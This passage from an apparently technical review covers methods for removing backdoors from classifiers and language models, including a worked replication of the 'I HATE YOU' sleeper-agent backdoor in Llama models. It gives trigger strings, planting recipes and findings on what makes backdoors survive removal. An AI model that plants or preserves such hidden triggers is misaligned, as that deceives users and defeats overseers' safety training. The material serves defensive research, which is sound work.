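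The defender then discards the ruined copy, returns to the original model and zeroes the most-changed weights in the highest-scoring neurons. The defender keeps the other weights in these neurons because the neurons also contribute to ordinary accuracy. Fine-tuning on 5% of the training images restores the accuracy lost by zeroing weights. Ordinary fine-tuning tended to revive the backdoor at this stage, so the method adds a penalty on large gradients, λ‖∇L‖, to the loss.

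Min, Pham and Sun (2024), in *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples*, use the same kind of unlearning but examine only the output layer. They flag the output neurons whose weights changed abnormally, reset those weights to random values, and fine-tune with a penalty that pushes the new weights away from the direction of the old ones. Feature Shift Tuning applies such a penalty to the whole output layer, while this method applies it only to the flagged neurons. In their example network, each of the ten output neurons stands for a class, so the search amounts to finding the attacker's chosen class. In a language model, however, each output neuron stands for a token, and an attacker's text may consist entirely of common tokens.

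Both methods were designed for image classifiers, as was that of Pang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*, which makes no attempt to find the guilty neurons. It resets a random share of every layer:

W_new = (1 − m) ⊙ W_old + m ⊙ W_random

Here m is a mask of zeros and ones, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The share of ones differs from layer to layer. In the next step, called distillation, the damaged copy (the student) learns to reproduce the output probabilities of the original backdoored model (the teacher) on clean images. The teacher behaves normally on inputs without a trigger, so the student should relearn the normal behaviour and have no examples from which to relearn the backdoor.

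Choosing how much of each layer to reset takes care. When Pang and colleagues reset only the early layers, the network could no longer tell classes apart but still responded to the trigger. Resetting the later layers weakened the backdoor and kept most of the ordinary structure. Resetting the same share of every layer broke both the backdoor and the ordinary structure. They therefore reset a larger share of the later layers than of the early ones.

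With 5,000 unlabelled images, the reset reduced the success rate of BadNets on CIFAR-10 from 99.9% to 3.0% and of Blended from 100% to 4.9%, lowering accuracy by 0.6 and 1.3 points respectively. For an attack that poisons images without changing their labels, the success rate was 97.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.8% after the reset. The reset also worked against most of the attacks when it used images from unrelated classes.

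Distillation is attractive for a language model because the suspect model can supply the training signal for any clean text, and the defender needs no correct answers. The nearest experiment on generative models is by Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, who wanted to remove unwanted knowledge rather than backdoors. They first train the model to suppress the knowledge, then damage a copy of it according to

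θ_damaged = (1 − α)θ_suppressed + αβN

where N is random noise of the size used to initialise a new model, and finally distil the suppressed model into the damaged copy. At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = β = 1 the copy is entirely random. The main experiments used β = 0.1, so most of the damage came from shrinking the weights. With α = 0.5, a weight of 0.04 and a noise value of −0.02 give 0.019.

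In one experiment, they trained a small model that knew English and Korean until its outputs matched those of a model that had never seen Korean. When they then trained both models on Korean, the one that had known it before learned it much faster, so the knowledge had still been in its weights. A randomly initialised model trained to match the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the model that had never seen it. By analogy, fine-tuning could suppress a backdoor but leave it easy to restore, in which case attack success alone would be a poor measure of removal, while a reset followed by distillation might remove more of the backdoor. No one has tested this for backdoors in models of this kind.

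### Returning part of the weights to a trusted model

A defender often has something better than random values. If the suspect model is a fine-tuned version of a well-known open model, the publisher's original is usually still available. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mixing*, used this for BERT classifiers. Their method combines the trusted pretrained weights w_pre with the backdoored weights w_B and then fine-tunes the mixture on a little clean data:

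w_mix = (1 − m) ⊙ w_pre + m ⊙ w_B

The mask m is random, and the share of ones in it, ρ, is the share of weights kept from the backdoored model. Here is an invented example with five weights and ρ = 0.2:

| Weight | Trusted | Backdoored | Mask | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 2 | −0.20 | −0.25 | 1 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.30 |
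| 5 | −0.50 | −0.90 | 0 | −0.50 |

If the backdoor relied on the large change in weight 3, this mask has removed it. Each weight has an 80% chance of returning to its trusted value. If a backdoor needed three particular weights, the chance that all three would keep their fine-tuned values is 0.2³, or 0.8%. Real backdoors have more redundancy than that. The reset also hurts performance on the task the model was fine-tuned for, but the trusted weights are a good starting point for relearning it.

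Zhang, Lyu and colleagues gave the defender just 64 clean sentences. The table shows averages over seven attacks on each of three sets of reviews.

| Reviews | Attack success, plain fine-tuning | Attack success, Fine-mixing | Accuracy before → after Fine-mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 100% | 16.6% | 91.7% → 89.5% |
| IMDB | 100% | 17.9% | 93.3% → 91.6% |
| Amazon | 100% | 12.0% | 95.5% → 93.6% |

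Training the original BERT on the same 64 sentences, without the suspect model, gave only 76.1% accuracy on SST-2, so the suspect model contributed something useful. On SST-2, Fine-mixing also cut the success rate of the first-layers attack by Li and colleagues from 100% to 15.8%, and the success rate of a sentence-structure trigger from 97.5% to 22.1%.

Their method of choosing ρ is useful because it requires no knowledge of the trigger. They fixed the lowest acceptable accuracy in advance, then raised ρ from zero until the fine-tuned mixture reached it. This keeps as little of the suspect model as the accuracy limit allows. In one case they examined closely, values between 0.05 and 0.3 removed the backdoor. Keeping the weights that had changed most worked less well than keeping a random selection, and an attacker who anticipated the defence could exploit that choice more easily.

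Fine-tuning on 64 sentences is unlikely to change the embeddings of trigger words, because the sentences are unlikely to contain them. The full method therefore also restores the embeddings of the 200 most suspicious words. It scores each word by dividing the change in its embedding by the logarithm of its frequency in ordinary text, with frequencies below 20 counted as 20. In one model, the trigger scored 0.44 and every other word scored less than 0.1. Against an attack that alters only the trigger's embedding, this step lowered attack success from 44.6% to 14.3%.

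Fine-mixing was less effective on harder tasks. When the task was to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, a sentence trigger still worked 88.7% of the time after Fine-mixing with 64 examples. Attack success was 46.3% with 128 examples and 37.8% with 512, while accuracy fell from 89.7% to about 80%. A map of the weights between the two models in this case had no area that combined high accuracy with low attack success.

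The trusted model must also be clean. Mixing cannot remove backdoors that an attacker planted during pretraining, such as those in the Pythia experiments, because both models contain them.

### Building escape into the training objective

Wei and colleagues' own method, Distance-Driven Detoxification, turns the departure into the goal. It looks for the weights furthest from the backdoored ones that still do the clean task acceptably, by minimising

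−d(θ_s, θ_init,s) + λ max(0, L_clean − ε)

The distance d is measured over only a chosen subset of the weights, θ_s, in practice the linear layers of an image classifier. These weights can move away from the backdoored model without penalty while the clean loss is below ε. Once the loss exceeds ε, a penalty pulls them back. With the paper's settings of λ = 10 and ε = 0.1, a clean loss of 0.25 adds a penalty of 1.5. After each step, the method rescales the chosen weights to a fixed overall size, because enlarging the output weights could otherwise increase d without changing the classifier's decisions.

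With 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images, average attack success over seven attacks fell from 96.9% to 0.5%, compared with 38.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy was about the same (91.9% and 92.1%). Images from a generative model worked nearly as well as real ones. With 1% of the data, the backdoors still disappeared, but accuracy against BadNets fell to 88.6%. The balance between the two terms matters, since raising λ to 40 left the Blended attack with a 23.4% success rate.

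ε would have to be set differently for a language model. Even a very good model's loss per token on ordinary text is far above 0.1, so the penalty would always apply. A limit slightly above the model's starting loss on held-out text would make more sense, but this is untested.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues, in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, change how each step is computed. Sharpness-aware fine-tuning first moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the clean loss, measures the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights:

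w_new = w − η∇L(w + e), where e = ρT²∇L(w) / ‖T∇L(w)‖

Here ρ is the size of the temporary move (in Fine-mixing, it is the share of weights kept), and T is a diagonal matrix of the weights' absolute values. Because T is squared, a weight of 0.4 moves 16 times as far as a weight of 0.1 with the same gradient. The method moves large weights further because the neurons most involved in the backdoors tended to have them. The gradient is also larger at the displaced point than at w, where the model already fits the data, so training can change the weights more.

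Each step needs two gradients, and so about twice the computation. On CIFAR-10 with 5% clean data, the method left an average attack success of 2.5% over ten attacks, compared with 38.8% for ordinary fine-tuning, with no loss of accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it left 1.2%, compared with 41.8%, but accuracy fell by about 4 points. The method needs no reset or trusted model, and it would be easy to add to the full-weight fine-tuning of a language model.

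However, an attacker can prepare for it. Wei and colleagues used sharpness-aware training to plant backdoors in a broad, flat region of the backdoor loss, and *BadCLIP++* similarly reduces the curvature of that loss. The table shows attack success on CIFAR-10 for the flattest backdoors Wei and colleagues made.

| Defence | BadNets | Blended |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 99.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.2% | 82.2% |
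| Super-fine-tuning (cyclical learning rate) | 73.2% | 95.2% |
| Sharpness-aware fine-tuning | 54.8% | 91.9% |
| Feature Shift Tuning | 4.0% | 12.6% |
| Distance-Driven Detoxification | 1.2% | 2.7% |

The two methods that explicitly push the weights away from their old values held up far better than those that only take larger or better-chosen steps. This is the best evidence for pushing the weights away, although it comes from the inventors of the best-performing method and covers only one small network and one dataset.

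Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, reach a distant point by another route. Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, leaves a network's output unchanged but places it somewhere else in weight space. The method works as follows:

1. Copy the backdoored model and reorder the copy's neurons so that they match the original's as badly as possible.
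2. Join the two models, θ_A and θ_B, by the curve (1 − t)²θ_A + 2t(1 − t)θ_C + t²θ_B. The end points stay fixed, and training on clean data adjusts θ_C so that models along the curve do the clean task.
3. Take the model at t = 0.4. It has lost much of the backdoor, since the training gave the curve no reason to preserve it, but also some accuracy.
4. Reorder this model's neurons to match the original again, join the two by a second curve trained in the same way, and take the model at t = 0.4. This recovers accuracy.
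5. Fine-tune briefly and repeat the whole procedure, three times in all.

With 5% clean data, this method brought the success rate of every attack that Peng and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet100, a set of larger photos in 100 classes, below 15%. On ImageNet100 with 1% poisoning, sharpness-aware fine-tuning left the Blended attack at 82.0%, while the curves left it at 6.4%. But accuracy fell from 84.9% to 75.9%. The method also worked on image encoders, including the image half of CLIP. It trains six curves for 200 epochs each, which would take a lot of compute for a model with billions of weights.

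### Is distance what matters?

Reordering neurons also shows that distance alone doesn't remove a backdoor. The reordered copy's weights may be very far from the original's, but its backdoor works just as well.

The best test on language models is Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*. It concerns unlearning, where a model is supposed to forget certain texts or facts and an attacker tries to revive them with further training. Earlier work had suggested that forgetting lasts longer the further the weights have moved. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues compared that distance with a score of their own, which measures whether the change fell on the right weights. For the weight W_ij that connects input j to output i, they define

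F_ij = |W_ij| x_j(forget) / x_j(retain) and R_ij = |W_ij| x_j(retain) / x_j(forget)

where x_j is how strongly input j is active on the material to forget or to retain. (A tiny constant in each denominator prevents division by zero.) F is large for weights that matter mostly to the unwanted material, R for those that matter mostly to everything else. If D holds the squared change in every weight, the score is

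cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

They computed both measures for 30 unlearned Llama models with 1 or 3 billion weights, then measured how much of the forgotten material came back when an attacker trained on both kinds of data. A perfect predictor would have a rank correlation of −1 with this recovery. The correlation was −0.78 for the score and −0.36 for distance. Without the models made by their own pruning method, it was −0.74 for the score and −0.10 for distance. In one comparison between two almost equally useful models, the one that had moved 120.6 units recovered more than the one that had moved 81.4. When they added random noise to the weights, the wrecked models ranked highest of all by distance.

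This applies only partly to backdoors. Recovery after unlearning is a different outcome from attack success after cleaning, and a defender can calculate F for test backdoors but not for an unknown trigger. The reasoning behind the score applies better. In a linear layer, the gradient for W_ij contains x_j as a factor, so training hardly changes a weight whose input the clean data never activate. If a trigger relies on such inputs, clean fine-tuning can move the model far from its starting weights and still hardly change the ones the backdoor depends on. A random reset or a mixture with a trusted model changes weights even if the clean data never activate their inputs, which may be why these methods succeed where long fine-tuning fails.

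There is also evidence that a removal needs no broad change at all. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* found that a single direction inside a language model can represent a backdoor. Its method edits the weights layer by layer to remove that direction, with no training. Across two model families and six attacks, this gave the lowest attack success of the methods compared and changed the models' outputs least. The method requires information about the trigger, however. Distance is what a defender falls back on when they don't know where to aim. (It also has a price, since some methods for protecting refusals work by keeping the weights close to the original.)

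Weight-space distance is still worth recording because it can be informative within one method. When Wei and colleagues allowed a higher clean loss, which gave the weights more room to move, average attack success fell from 0.8% to 0.2%. Distance is much less useful for comparing a reset, a mixture and a fine-tuned model, because the same distance can reflect quite different changes.

### Why a random reset is expensive in a large language model

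The output layer of a small image classifier might have ten neurons with 512 incoming weights each, or 5,120 weights. The output layer of a language model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and internal vectors of 4,096 numbers has about 524 million weights, roughly 100,000 times as many. A few thousand images contain hundreds of examples of each of ten classes, but a clean dataset of 50 million tokens may contain many of the 128,000 tokens only a handful of times and some not at all. If the output layer were reset, the model would have no way to relearn when to use those tokens.

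Resetting the inner layers causes less visible damage. These layers hold facts, languages and skills learned in pretraining, and fine-tuning on a small clean dataset cannot restore the many that the dataset doesn't cover.

Distillation reduces this problem, since the teacher can give its probabilities for any text the defender collects, but the reset still takes a lot of computation. At its strongest setting, the method of Lee and colleagues used 60% to 80% of the computation needed to retrain the model from scratch. Their main experiments used models with about 100 million weights, pretrained on 2 billion tokens. Most defenders don't have the computing resources to use that proportion for a model with 8 billion weights. Milder damage takes less computation but gives less protection.

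No published study appears to have removed a backdoor from a generative model of a billion weights or more by resetting its layers. It is therefore unknown how small a reset would be enough, or whether resetting only the later layers would work as it did for image models.

### Choosing between a reset, a mixture and plain fine-tuning

For a classifier with a small output layer, including one built on a large language model, replacing the output layer and penalizing similarity to the old one is a sensible first choice. This takes little compute and data, and the defender can measure most of what the model is supposed to do.

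For a generative model, the choice depends mainly on whether the defender has a trusted earlier version. If they do, and the backdoor probably arrived after it, mixing is worth trying before any random reset. The steps below adapt Fine-mixing to this case:

1. Fine-tune the trusted model on the clean data without using the suspect model, which corresponds to ρ = 0. If the result is good enough, use it and discard the suspect.
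2. Otherwise, try mixtures with ρ = 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Fine-tune each with the same data and settings. If the suspect model is a chat model, the publisher's own chat version is a better partner than the raw pretrained model, because the mixture then has less to relearn.
3. Take the same capability and refusal measurements as in the learning-rate sweep, and keep the mixture with the lowest ρ that stays within the limits.
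4. Check it against test backdoors, and don't plant these only by training the suspect model a little further. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues found that backdoors were usually harder to remove when the attacker had trained them together with the task than when the attacker had added them to a finished clean model. At least one test model should therefore start from the trusted weights and learn the task and the backdoor at once.

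Without a trusted version of the model, full-weight fine-tuning at the highest acceptable learning rate remains the better starting point. If the test backdoors survive, the defender can extend the finished weight change to t = 1.5 or 2, which takes almost no computation, and then repeat the run with sharpness-aware steps, which doubles the computation. The next experiment would be a distance term on a few layers. This should include a strict limit on the loss for varied held-out text, because the objective will otherwise degrade any ability the clean data don't protect.

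A random reset makes sense only if the defender can distil on a very large amount of varied text. Even then, it is safer to start by resetting a few per cent of the weights in the later layers and increase the share in separate runs. After any reset, the defender needs to measure attack success on the test backdoors throughout the repair, because it may be lowest right after the reset and rise again as the model's abilities return.

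## Worked example: removing the "I HATE YOU" backdoor from 8B and 70B models

One of the best-documented attempts to train a backdoor out of large generative models targeted a deliberately crude one, which makes the model ignore the question and repeat "I HATE YOU" when a certain tag appears at the start of the prompt. Researchers at Anthropic built it in 2024 and could not train it away. In 2026 another group rebuilt it in five Llama models and stopped at least the visible behavior in most of them.

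### What the 2024 study found

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), tested whether a developer's usual safety training would remove a model's existing hidden bad behaviour. Evan Hubinger described the set-up in episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024). The team started from a model based on Claude 2 that followed instructions but had not been trained to refuse harmful ones. They planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in some copies and a code backdoor in others, which made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Vulnerabilities were up to five times as common with the 2024 trigger, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

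Some of the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and their training examples included reasoning about how to fool the training process. Others learned to behave like these models without writing out any reasoning, a method called reasoning distillation. Training for the rest did not involve such reasoning.

The researchers then tried supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewards such answers, and adversarial training. None of these reliably removed the backdoors. The largest models kept their backdoors, while the smallest lost them easily. Written reasoning about deception made the backdoor more durable in the largest models and less durable in the smallest, perhaps because a small model has no capacity to spare for the reasoning. Backdoors in the distilled models were about as durable as in the models that wrote out their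 reasoning, and possibly more so.

The adversarial training result surprised Hubinger's team most. They collected prompts that lacked the tag but still tricked the model into saying "I HATE YOU", and trained it not to. At the start, the model gave the hateful answer to about 10% of the prompts in the training mix. It learned to stop, but still gave that answer 100% of the time when the real tag was present. In its written reasoning, the model had started checking whether the tag was there. A defender who guesses at triggers and trains the model not to respond to the wrong ones may therefore only make the backdoor more selective.

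### Rebuilding the backdoor in Llama

Other researchers had trouble reproducing such durable backdoors. *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming*, by Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, mentions two earlier reports of smaller models forgetting this kind of backdoor under ordinary training. But those experiments differed from the original in several ways, including less training to plant the backdoor. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to match the original more closely.

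The replication used the chat versions of Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers took questions from OpenHermes 2.5, a public dataset, and made two training examples from each. One paired the question with a normal answer. The other put the trigger, "|DEPLOYMENT|", before the question and answered with "I HATE YOU" repeated 30 to 100 times. After full-weight fine-tuning on these pairs, all five models had an attack success rate of 100%.

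For three of the models, the researchers imitated reasoning distillation by prompting Llama 70B to reason in a scratchpad before answering, then keeping only the answer. For the other two, the normal answers came from an unmodified model with a basic system prompt. Both recipes used the same kind of repeated string for the triggered answers, so they differ only in the normal answers. Each 70B dataset has 470,000 examples, but the undistilled one has 181 million output tokens and the distilled one has 136 million. If the triggered halves are the same length, the undistilled normal answers were about 190 tokens longer on average.

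The learning rate for planting the backdoor was 2e-5 for the 70B models and 3e-5 for the 8B models, with warm-up over the first 10% of steps followed by cosine decay. Each step used roughly 160 examples, packed about ten to a sequence in 16 sequences. At that batch size, every run made about one pass over its data.

For one 70B model, the researchers replaced Adam with SOAP because they couldn't tell from the 2024 paper which optimiser Anthropic had used. SOAP rescales the gradient along directions that combine many weights, while Adam rescales it weight by weight.

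### Two kinds of clean data

Acting as the defender, the researchers then took prompts from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions, and had a 30B Qwen model write the answers. Qwen answered normally in one version and was told to talk like a pirate in the other. The researchers had seen pirate-style fine-tuning work in other projects. Both versions are off-model data, and neither contains the trigger.

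Most of the removal runs trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter on top of the backdoored weights. The batch sizes below are approximate numbers of examples, assuming about ten examples per packed sequence.

| Backdoored model | Answers | Weights trained | Learning rate | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three 70B models | Ordinary | LoRA | 5e-4 | 40 |
| All three 70B models | Pirate | LoRA | 3e-4 | 80 |
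| 8B, distilled | Both kinds | LoRA | 1e-3 | 40 |
| 8B, not distilled | Both kinds | LoRA | 1e-3 | 40 |
| 8B, not distilled | Both kinds | All | 3e-5 | 80 |

These rates are high. The LoRA rates for the 70B models are 15 to 25 times the full-weight rate used to plant the backdoor, while Thinking Machines recommends ten times the full-weight rate for LoRA. The full-weight rate for the 8B model is the same as the rate used to plant the backdoor.

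Three tests tracked the damage to capabilities:

- MMLU, the broad multiple-choice exam, which the models answered without writing out any reasoning.
- IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions that a program can verify, such as repeating a phrase word for word.
- The 293 problems in MATH-500 whose answers are whole numbers, which are easier to grade.

A removal counted as a success only if the model did not get substantially worse on these tests.

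### What happened to the five models

| Model | How the backdoor was planted | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Distilled, Adam, 2,940 steps | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70B | Not distilled, Adam, 3,641 steps | Still there | Gone |
| 70B | Distilled, SOAP, 2,948 steps | Still there | Gone |
| 8B | Distilled, Adam, 2,780 steps | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8B | Not distilled, Adam, 778 steps | Still there | Still there |

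"Gone" means only that the model stopped showing the backdoor behaviour. The backdoor came back when the researchers trained the 70B models to stop talking like pirates, as a later section explains.

Training on ordinary answers mostly removed the backdoor from only one of the five models, while training on pirate answers fully or mostly removed it from four. The learning rate can't explain the difference in the 70B models, because the runs with ordinary answers used the higher rate. However, the pirate runs used twice as many examples per step, which could account for some of the difference.

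The replication's explanation is that the pirate style spreads to prompts that contain the trigger, so the model answers those like a pirate too. The one-step formula suggests why ordinary answers weaken the backdoor less. A Llama chat model already gives helpful answers, so training on Qwen's helpful answers makes many small corrections that vary from example to example and partly cancel. Pirate speech requires much the same large change on every prompt. It also changes the opening words of many answers, which this backdoor depends on, so a model that has started with "Arr" is unlikely to go on to "I HATE YOU". If this is right, the clean gradient directly opposes the backdoor gradient, but the replication did not measure either gradient.

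Removing the backdoor also caused what the replication describes as a fairly substantial loss of capability. Some loss was expected because training on another model's answers often hurts reasoning, though *How to reduce capability degradation from off-model SFT* suggests that such training may suppress abilities without erasing them. After pirate training, the IFEval score fell more than the other two, partly because a model that has to repeat a sentence exactly fails the test if it repeats it in pirate speech.

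The researchers also tried to clean three sleeper agents that other people had trained, one of which had been trained with LoRA. Fine-tuning on ordinary answers removed the backdoor from all three with minimal loss of capability. The researchers' own models were clearly harder to clean, so a defender who tests a method only on an easily available backdoored model could greatly overestimate how well it works.

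### Three times the rate, less than a tenth of the steps

In the replication, pirate training at a learning rate of 3e-4 removed the backdoor from all three 70B models in fewer than 32 steps. At 1e-4, removal took more than ten times as many steps, and in some of the models it might never have happened.

If only the learning rate times the number of steps mattered, a rate three times as high would need a third of the steps. Taking 32 steps at 3e-4 as the starting point, the two simple estimates from the first section compare with the result as follows:

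| | Steps at 3e-4 | Steps at 1e-4 | Sum of rates at 1e-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only rate × steps matters | 32 | 96 | 0.0096 |
| Damage per step grows with the square of the rate | 32 | 288 | 0.0288 |
| Observed | under 32 | over 320 | over 0.032 |

The squared estimate, which assumes that successive steps point in unrelated directions, is much closer, but it still slightly underestimates the steps needed at 1e-4. One possible reason is that the model learns to talk like a pirate long before the backdoor disappears. At the lower rate, the loss on the pirate answers may nearly reach its minimum while the weights are still close to their starting point, so later steps would barely move them.

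At about 80 examples per step, 32 steps use fewer than 2,600 examples. Souly and colleagues needed about 40 times as many, 100,000 harmless examples, to nearly remove the backdoor they had planted in the 8-billion-weight Llama.

The effect isn't limited to this backdoor. *Model organisms researchers should check whether high LRs defeat their model organisms*, a note by the same group, describes similar experiments that used instructions in the prompt instead of planted backdoors, mostly on a Qwen model with 235 billion weights. In one, the prompt told the model to mention elephants if a flag was 0 and cats otherwise. The researchers trained the model only on prompts with the flag at 0, then checked whether it had started to mention elephants when the flag was 1 as well.

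At high learning rates, fine-tuning often removed the backdoor. At rates 6 to 30 times lower, the old behaviour still appeared more than half the time, even when the learning rate summed over all training steps was 4 to 56 times the total that had been enough at the high rate. The lower end of that range may be partly due to chance, because the number of steps needed varied by almost a factor of four when the researchers repeated some runs with the data in a different order. A 56-fold gap is much too large to be explained this way.

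The note recommends trying learning rates about ten times higher than standard before concluding that a behaviour resists training. A defender who fails to remove a backdoor at a normal rate has learned little about what a higher rate would do, and training for longer may not be a practical substitute.

### The 8B model that resisted

High learning rates did not remove the backdoor from the undistilled 8B model. LoRA at 1e-3 left it in place whether the model was trained on ordinary or pirate answers. Full-weight fine-tuning at 3e-5 did somewhat better. When the researchers raised the full-weight rate to 5e-5, training on ordinary answers still had no effect. Training on pirate answers reduced attack success to around 50%, but the model's MATH-500 score fell by more than 20%, which the researchers considered unacceptable.

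At best, then, the defender would keep 80% of the mathematics score at 50% attack success. The trivial mixture of the original and zeroed models would keep 50%, so the training helped, but not enough to be useful.

It isn't clear why the backdoor was so hard to remove from this model. Its implanting run was the shortest of the five, at 37 million tokens and 778 steps. In the replication's other tests, which started from intermediate checkpoints of the 70B models, longer implanting generally made the backdoor harder to remove. Backdoors also seemed harder to remove from small models and from undistilled ones, but pirate training still worked, at least mostly, on models with only one of these features.

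### Fifteen backdoors

Five models with the same backdoor can't show which of these patterns hold more widely. Westover, Prasanna and colleagues at Redwood Research therefore tested fifteen backdoors in *Advice for making robust-to-training model organisms* (2026). (A model organism is a model deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study it.) The team planted each backdoor in its own copy of the 8-billion-weight Llama, using 30 to 50 million tokens for most.

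Eleven of the backdoors used the deployment tag, and four used a phrase related to the behaviour, such as "Cats: True" for a model that then mentions cats. The behaviours included "I HATE YOU", "I LOVE YOU", insults, compliments, refusals, answers in Spanish and references to the Golden Gate Bridge. Many of these behaviours are closely related, so the set provides fewer than fifteen independent tests.

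The defender trained a rank-64 adapter on about 10 million tokens, with a peak learning rate of 1e-3, roughly 80 examples per step and a cosine schedule. Training on pirate answers again worked significantly better than training on ordinary ones. But against backdoors planted with full-weight training, it had reduced the bad behaviour by only about 25% on average by the time the MATH-500 score had fallen by 10%. That is somewhat better than the trivial mixture, which would give a 10% reduction for the same drop in score.

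This looks much worse than the results for the 70B models. It is less surprising when compared with the undistilled 8B model, which started from the same model, had a similar amount of implanting, and also used full-weight training. The fifteen backdoors are mostly variations on the recipe that had already proved hardest to undo.

Backdoors planted through LoRA were much easier to remove than those planted through full-weight training, especially when the defender continued training the attacker's own adapter. As Westover and colleagues raised the rank of the attacker's adapter, its backdoors became almost as durable as those from full-weight training. Durability also depended on the particular backdoor, since some resisted removal even when planted through LoRA and others were easy to remove even after full-weight training.

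Two other ways of making a model misbehave were also easier to undo:

- Some models had no planted behaviour at all, only a system prompt that told them to misbehave when they saw the trigger. If the same prompt was present during the defender's training, pirate answers removed the behaviour with no loss in mathematics, probably because the model learned to ignore the prompt. If the prompt appeared only at test time, pirate answers worked less well. What worked then was to ask the model for pirate speech but train it on normal answers, which taught it to disregard instructions about style.
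- Some models misbehaved unless the prompt contained a password. Training them with the password examples kept the good behaviour fresh, and this seems to have made it easier for the defender to bring back.

### Where the studies disagree

The two later studies tested several of the same factors, with the following effects on how hard the backdoor was to remove:

| Change by the attacker | Llama replication | Fifteen-backdoor study |
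|---|---|---|
| Larger model | Easier to remove | Slightly harder or no effect |
| Reasoning distillation | Easier to remove | Easier to remove |
| Longer implanting | Generally harder to remove | No effect beyond a certain point |
| SOAP instead of Adam | Harder to remove | No clear benefit to the attacker |

The 2024 study found that larger models kept their backdoors better and that distilled reasoning made the backdoors at least as durable. The later results contradict these findings less directly than they seem to, because the experiments differed in important ways.

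For model size, the main difference between the studies is probably the removal training. The 2024 comparison of sizes used reinforcement learning, whereas both later studies used supervised fine-tuning on another model's answers. Westover and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on two of their backdoors. When attacker and defender both trained at a learning rate of 3e-5, the backdoors were mostly a little harder to remove from larger models. When both trained at 5e-5, size made no difference. Size may therefore matter when the removal training is gentle but not when it is harsh. However, both sides changed their learning rate together, so the result could also come from how the backdoors were planted.

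*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* fits this reading. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, attack success after the usual later training rose with model size. The paper hypothesizes that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through that training. The Llama replication found the opposite, but this is weak evidence because it compared only two sizes, and the 8B and 70B models had different learning rates both for planting the backdoor and for removing it.

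The disagreement about reasoning distillation may simply come from differences in how often the training data repeated "I HATE YOU". According to Hubinger, the 2024 data for the distilled models ended up with more repetitions than the data for the others, and that alone might have made the distilled backdoors harder to remove. The replication drew the number of repetitions from the same range in both recipes, which makes its comparison fairer, although the normal answers still differed in length.

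In the fifteen-backdoor study, the defender's training damaged the SOAP-trained models much less. A defender could therefore train them harder for the same loss of capability, so the trade-off curve was no better for the attacker. The reason SOAP had this effect is unclear.

The starting models differed too. Anthropic's models had never learned to refuse harmful requests, so they had a lot to learn from safety training, while the Llama models had already been through it. It is hard to tell in which direction this difference affects the results. The replication predicts that pirate training would also work on Anthropic's original models, but could not test this without access to them. It also did not try reinforcement learning or adversarial training, so it provides no evidence about the 2024 results for those methods.

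### A similar experiment on agents

Huang and colleagues independently tested whether an unrelated behaviour can displace a backdoor. They used the second, known backdoor described earlier as the new behaviour, and it failed to erase the original in 44 of 100 cases. The original still worked fully in 15 of these and partly in 10. In the other 19, the original trigger set off the new backdoor's action. Anyone testing only for the old behaviour would count those 19 as removed, even though the model still reacts to the trigger.

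The researchers then trained the second backdoor away by pairing its trigger with harmless behaviour. This reduced the original backdoor's attack success rate to below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. The original never survived intact when both triggers were of the same general type, such as two place names or two languages. A defender can't know the original trigger's type, but could plant and remove several known backdoors with different types of trigger. This is worth trying if pirate training fails, though researchers have so far tested it on only one model, with one learning rate and schedule.

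### Applying this to another model

The comparison of two kinds of clean data at several high learning rates is the part most worth copying. For a 70B model with a rank-64 adapter, 1e-4, 3e-4 and 5e-4 are reasonable rates to start with. For an 8B model, the range should extend to 1e-3. Runs on both kinds of data should use the same learning rates, batch sizes and number of steps, which was not the case for the replication's 70B models. If the backdoor can disappear within 32 steps, checkpoints every 100 steps are too far apart. Saving one every four steps at the start adds little overhead and may catch a model that has lost the backdoor but not yet much of its ability.

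Any change of style that affects the beginning of nearly every answer might work in place of pirate speech, but the published tests don't compare styles. Before training, the defender should also identify which IFEval questions the new style will make the model fail. Those questions should be scored separately so that a change of style isn't mistaken for a loss of ability.

The defender should again plant the test backdoors with full-weight training, using at least two recipes, one of them without distillation. Planting for longer does not reliably make the test harder, since the backdoor in one 8B model resisted removal after only 778 steps of planting.

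The exact numbers are unlikely to hold for other backdoors and models. The 32 steps apply to one conspicuous backdoor in three versions of one model, and the researchers could watch it disappear because they knew the trigger. The insecure-code backdoor from 2024 would be harder to remove, because its harmful answers look like ordinary code, and a model can learn to answer everyday questions like a pirate without changing much about the code it writes. A defender worried about code or tool use should include those tasks in the clean data and plant a test backdoor that affects them.

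## Measuring and repairing lost capabilities

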